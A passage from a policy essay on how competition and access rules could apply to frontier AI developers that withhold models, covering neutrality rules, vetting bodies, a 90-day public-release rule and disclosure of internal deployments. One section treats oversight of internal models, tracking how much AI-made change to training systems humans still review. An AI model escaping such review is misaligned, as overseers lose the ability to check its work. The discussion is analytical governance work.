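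Proving dominance could be difficult. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), a company with less than 40% of the market is generally unlikely to be dominant. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs in 2025 at 40%, with OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. A regulator could define the market more narrowly, as models able to break into well-protected systems, and a single developer might then have all of it. But the regulator would first have to show that a product nobody sells can form a market. Besanson estimates that antitrust enforcement after the fact also takes five to ten years, far longer than most leads in AI last.

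### A neutrality rule for APIs

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law that would apply without proof of market dominance. It would forbid anyone who offers a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks) to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers. The ban would cover price, speed, reliability and access to versions, and would count the developer's own applications as customers. A developer also couldn't give its own products priority on scarce computers, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an outside firm's confidential information to compete with it. Ramzanali and Rajan say Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under this law.

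They also argue that even if rivals overtake each other every few months, a short lead may be enough to abuse, because it can win lasting control of a market when the technology changes fast. They call this pattern, in which each leader briefly has monopoly power, a "serial monopoly". The worry is reasonable for application firms, which can run out of money in those months.

The idea comes from net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must not favour some internet traffic over the rest. But a broadband company's business is selling internet access, so it has to keep doing so. A developer can close its API and sell applications instead, and the draft law has no clause against this. *Net Neutrality for AI*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's shorter account of the proposal, describes the rule as covering developers that make an API available to outsiders. The draft law's wording is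 a little broader, since selling an application built on a model might count as a way to "offer" the model. It is unclear whether a firm that the developer never accepted as a customer could complain.

A developer's temptation to close its API depends on how much it earns from the API. In this invented example, two developers each keep their best model for their own applications and sell an older one through an API. Each cell shows annual profit in billions of dollars, first from the API and then from applications.

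| | Large API business | Small API business |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 10 + 12 = 22 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Obey it and sell the best model to everyone | 12 + 7 = 19 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| Close the API | 0 + 14 = 14 | 0 + 13 = 13 |

The first developer obeys the rule, but the second closes its API, so outside firms lose even the older model. Anthropic is more like the first, because business and API sales bring in most of its revenue. OpenAI would lose a smaller share of its revenue by closing its API, which Besanson estimated brought in about 34% of the total in early 2026.

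Legislators could require a year's notice before a developer closes an API, to at least give outside firms time to move. They could also extend the rule to developers that sell only applications, but then they would have to address prices. A developer could charge its own application and its rivals the same very high fee, because its own payment never leaves the company. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the fee or check whether an efficient rival could pay it and still make a profit.

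The safety exceptions also need work. A developer could refuse companies on government sanctions or security lists. Another clause was presumably meant to let developers prevent malicious use, but it appears in a list of things the law does not require. Read literally, it says only that developers don't have to prevent misuse. That is easy to fix. It is harder to decide whether a developer may withhold an entire model because some customers might misuse it, and the draft leaves this to whoever decides what counts as "unreasonable" discrimination.

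### Besanson's conditions for restricted tiers

Besanson first set out a narrower scheme with Marcelo Celani in February 2026. It would apply only to gatekeepers, meaning developers that many outside firms depend on. They would have to give rivals' applications the same quality of service as their own, within a small tolerance, and offer similar customers fair terms. A gatekeeper whose assistant chooses outside tools for users would also have to keep records that an auditor could check for favouritism.

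In April Besanson added a fourth part for models that only some customers can use. A developer that restricts a model would have three duties:

1. It must publish its reason in advance.
2. It must admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need. An audit would check the list of partners, and excluding a competitor for commercial reasons would count as discrimination.
3. It must publish the technical conditions under which it will release the model more widely, and review them periodically.

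If the developer did all this, the authorities would presume the restriction is legitimate. This is the most useful part of the scheme, because it lets a developer act quickly on a real danger but makes it harder to keep a temporary restriction forever. A start-up that knows what has to happen before a release can also plan for the release.

Besanson judged in April that Project Glasswing already met all three conditions, which was generous. Anthropic had published its reason and admitted competitors such as Google and Microsoft, but a few dozen organisations can't have been everyone with a legitimate need to find flaws in software. Anthropic had also promised wider release once it had better safeguards, but it hadn't said how good they had to be.

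The scheme is inconsistent about which developers it would bind. It applies only when four conditions hold together: outside firms depend on the model, the developer competes with them across several kinds of product, switching is costly, and the developer discriminates. A developer can meet the last condition if the tier gap multiplied by partner exclusivity exceeds 0.2, and Besanson's estimates for Glasswing give 0.24 to 0.38. But Besanson scores Anthropic at only 0.30 for integration in cybersecurity, below the required 0.5. By the scheme's own rules, Anthropic would therefore owe none of these duties for Mythos Preview, yet the paper lists it for conditional designation.

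A developer that keeps a model entirely in-house would be even harder to cover under such rules, because it has no partners to audit. Treating the developer's own application as a partner would solve this. Any outside firm with a comparable need could then ask why it was refused access.

The duties also don't show whether a restriction works. A developer could publish a sincere reason and a sensible plan for a restriction that prevents almost no harm, perhaps because criminals can already rent a similar model. Besanson hopes the duties will separate restrictions that prevent harm from those that only exclude rivals, but someone would still have to estimate how much harm each restriction prevents.

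### Letting an independent body choose the customers

A weakness of vetted programmes is that the developer decides whether its own competitors get in. Shevlane's suggestion that an independent body could set the rules of access would address this. The body would publish its criteria for each tier. For a hacking model, it might require proof of identity, permission to test the systems involved, secure computers and detailed records of use. It would decide within a fixed time, give reasons and hear appeals. The developer could suspend a customer in an emergency, but would have to justify this within days.

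Such a body would have no reason to turn away a rival, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at recognising criminals. Suppose 1,000 honest firms and 10 criminal ones apply, and it rejects 5% of the honest firms and 90% of the criminal ones. It admits 950 honest firms and one criminal firm, and 50 of the 59 firms it rejects are honest. Admitting one criminal firm under close monitoring may be an acceptable risk if the model can find software flaws, but probably not if it could help someone design a pandemic virus. In that case, the body should admit very few users or none.

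The vetting body would depend on the developer for most of what it knew about the model. Its staff might be former employees of the developer or hope to work there later. It might also decide slowly, because people would blame it for admitting a criminal but rarely notice the honest firms it rejected. A national body would also be biased towards its own country's organisations. The American government let US organisations back onto Mythos 5 first, and an American vetting office would probably do the same, even if it treated Anthropic's competitors fairly.

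Vetting also helps outside firms only if the developer offers an access tier for them to join. A law would have to say when a developer must open one. Otherwise the developer can avoid the vetting process by selling only finished products.

### Ninety days in public before building a successor

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period before a new model can help build a better one, and would also require the model to be publicly available during that time. Under his rule, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been public for at least 90 days.

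He expects the rule to give developers more experience of how their models behave, alert governments and the public, keep the leading company from gaining too much power, and make races less intense. It would bind the whole industry and target what may be the largest use of these models. Patel cites a leaked investor letter, quoted at greater length by AdamYedidia, which estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

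The rule could slow research considerably. If Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, counts as the public version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview to build a successor until 7 September, 195 days after its staff began using the model widely. Under Amodei's wait alone, Anthropic could have started by 25 May. Anthropic never planned to release Model 2, so it would have had to stop using that model for any work that helped build new ones.

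The clearest danger is that developers would release models too early. Every week a company spent improving its safeguards would delay its research, so it would have a strong reason to call them good enough. The 90-day rule doesn't set a standard for those safeguards, so it needs a separate safety test before release, run by someone who doesn't gain from an early date. Foreign developers outside the rule could also train on the public model's answers while its owner waited. Having the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research would reduce this problem, but they could still train on its answers about other subjects.

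Patel's rule would limit how far a developer could pull ahead in secret, but outside firms would gain less than they might expect, because the developer could still keep a whole line of business to itself. If a chatbot counts as public deployment, a developer could satisfy the rule without offering an API, and nobody else could build on the model. The rule also restricts only the use of a model to build its successor, so a developer could run a profitable scanning service on a withheld model for years, provided it used other models for its research.

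### Disclosing what runs inside the company

Requiring developers to report on the models they use internally would be less drastic. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a list of questions about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Under the proposal, developers would answer the questions every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

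If a developer can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How far do its internal models differ from its public ones in what they can do?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What share of changes to the systems that train frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

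The second question matters most for competition. The answer would tell outside firms roughly how far behind they were, and a regulator could use it to estimate Besanson's tier gap without relying on leaks. The last question is more useful for safety. If reviewers checked 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, a regulator would know that the company was handing control to its models faster than people could check their work.

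The proposal does not cover every in-house product. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the developer's core systems. This definition sensibly includes models that the public can also use, but it leaves out a withheld model that only runs a product for customers. A developer could therefore sell bookkeeping done by such a model without reporting anything about it. Legislators could close this gap by extending the definition to models that run products.

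Developers can also write misleading reports. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to do so is weak, because a written record could later embarrass the developer, but that seems too optimistic for companies with shareholders and close rivals. A disclosure can also be accurate but uninformative, such as Anthropic's statement that its speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Outside checks would help more, and they are feasible. Since the paper was submitted, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

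Disclosure might intensify the race it is meant to expose, because if a company reported that it had moved half its computers from serving customers to research, its rivals might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore show sensitive figures only to regulators or evaluators. This is a fair compromise, though it leaves outside firms with less information for planning.

### When less competition may be safer

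Competition authorities usually want more firms selling more of a product at a lower price. They can want the opposite for a dangerous product, because every extra sale may also harm people who had no part in it. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan made the related point that a polluting monopolist sells less than competing firms would, so it also pollutes less.

The earlier example of a job that costs $20 in computing shows when this happens. If several developers sell equally good models, the price falls to $20 and customers buy 120 jobs. A monopolist charges $80 and sells 60. The table shows the total benefit to customers and developers, minus the harm to everyone else.

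| Harm to others per job | Competition, 120 jobs | Monopoly, 60 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7,200 | $5,400 |
| $30 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| $60 | $0 | $1,800 |

Competition is better for society if each job does less than $30 of harm, and the monopoly is better if each does more. Above $60, society would be best off with fewer jobs than even the monopolist sells.

The example differs most from real AI models in assuming that every job is equally dangerous. A high price is more likely to exclude a poor hospital than a rich criminal. Vetting customers or blocking dangerous requests can prevent the same harm while still allowing harmless jobs. Some jobs also protect other people, as when a company repairs a flaw that intruders could have used to reach its customers, so more competition to sell such repairs benefits other people as well as the buyers.

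Safety is a stronger reason to limit competition between developers than between the firms that build on their models. Developers that race each other may cut short their safety tests. Ten bookkeeping start-ups using one monitored API don't make the model any more capable, though each gives attackers another way to reach it. So it can be reasonable to slow competition between frontier developers and still insist that application firms get access to a model's harmless capabilities.

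A monopoly on a dangerous capability creates another danger, because one company then decides how to use it. The case for limiting the number of suppliers therefore depends on strong outside control over those that remain.

### A test for refusals on safety grounds

Most of these rules don't fully cover a developer that never opens its model:

| Rule | Developer sells only applications | Developer uses the model only for research |
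|---|---|---|
| US competition law | Very unlikely to require access | Very unlikely to require access |
| Article 102 | Applies if the developer is dominant and rivals can't do without the model | Unlikely to require access |
| Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule | Unclear | Doesn't apply |
| Besanson's scheme | Unclear, with no partners to audit | Doesn't apply |
| Patel's 90 days | Applies only if the model also helps build its successor | Applies to work on its successor |
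| Charnock and colleagues' disclosures | Apply only if the model also does privileged work | Apply |

The following test is a synthesis of these proposals, and no law contains it. It would apply to any developer that sells a product running on a frontier model but refuses outside firms access to that model for safety reasons, whether or not it sells an API. An independent body would decide, and the developer would have to show that it meets four conditions:

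1. There is a specific danger. The developer names the capability, gives evidence that the model has it, and estimates how much harm the refusal prevents, given what is already on sale.
2. No milder remedy would work. The developer has considered blocking the dangerous requests, vetting customers, and letting outside firms build on a narrow, monitored interface.
3. The developer's own products get equal treatment. If its application uses the model through a narrow interface with strict checks, an outside firm that accepts the same checks can use the same interface on terms that would let an efficient rival make a profit.
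4. The refusal expires after a fixed time, such as six months, unless the body renews it. It ends sooner if an equally dangerous model goes on general sale.

The third condition would require the most change. Under in-house operation, normally only the developer can run the application, but the safety argument usually supports only restricting what people can ask the model. The developer could still refuse to let others run the application if it can show that its own staff must do so, perhaps because nobody else can secure it.

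Anthropic's refusal to sell general access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 would mostly satisfy these rules. The danger was specific, and the AI Security Institute's tests supported the claim. Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards it trusted for a public release, and it limited the restriction where it could by giving vetted partners access. Some of those partners were competitors, and Anthropic wasn't reserving the model for its own competing scanning product. It would have needed to add an expiry date and a way for other defenders to apply for access. A six-month refusal would have run until October, but Anthropic released Fable 5 after two months.

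Now suppose a developer uses a model with similar hacking abilities to run a bookkeeping service. It refuses access to every other bookkeeping company, saying that the model could help criminals break into banks, and sets no date for a review. The danger is real but unrelated to bookkeeping. The developer could block hacking requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or give rivals the same narrow interface its own service uses. The refusal fails the last three conditions, so the independent body should order access to the bookkeeping functions but let the developer withhold the hacking ability.

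If the developer could show that its filters didn't yet work, it could refuse general API access for six months, but it would still have to offer the narrow interface. If that interface were also unsafe to give a rival, the developer would have to explain why it was safe to let its own customers submit invoices and questions through nearly the same form.
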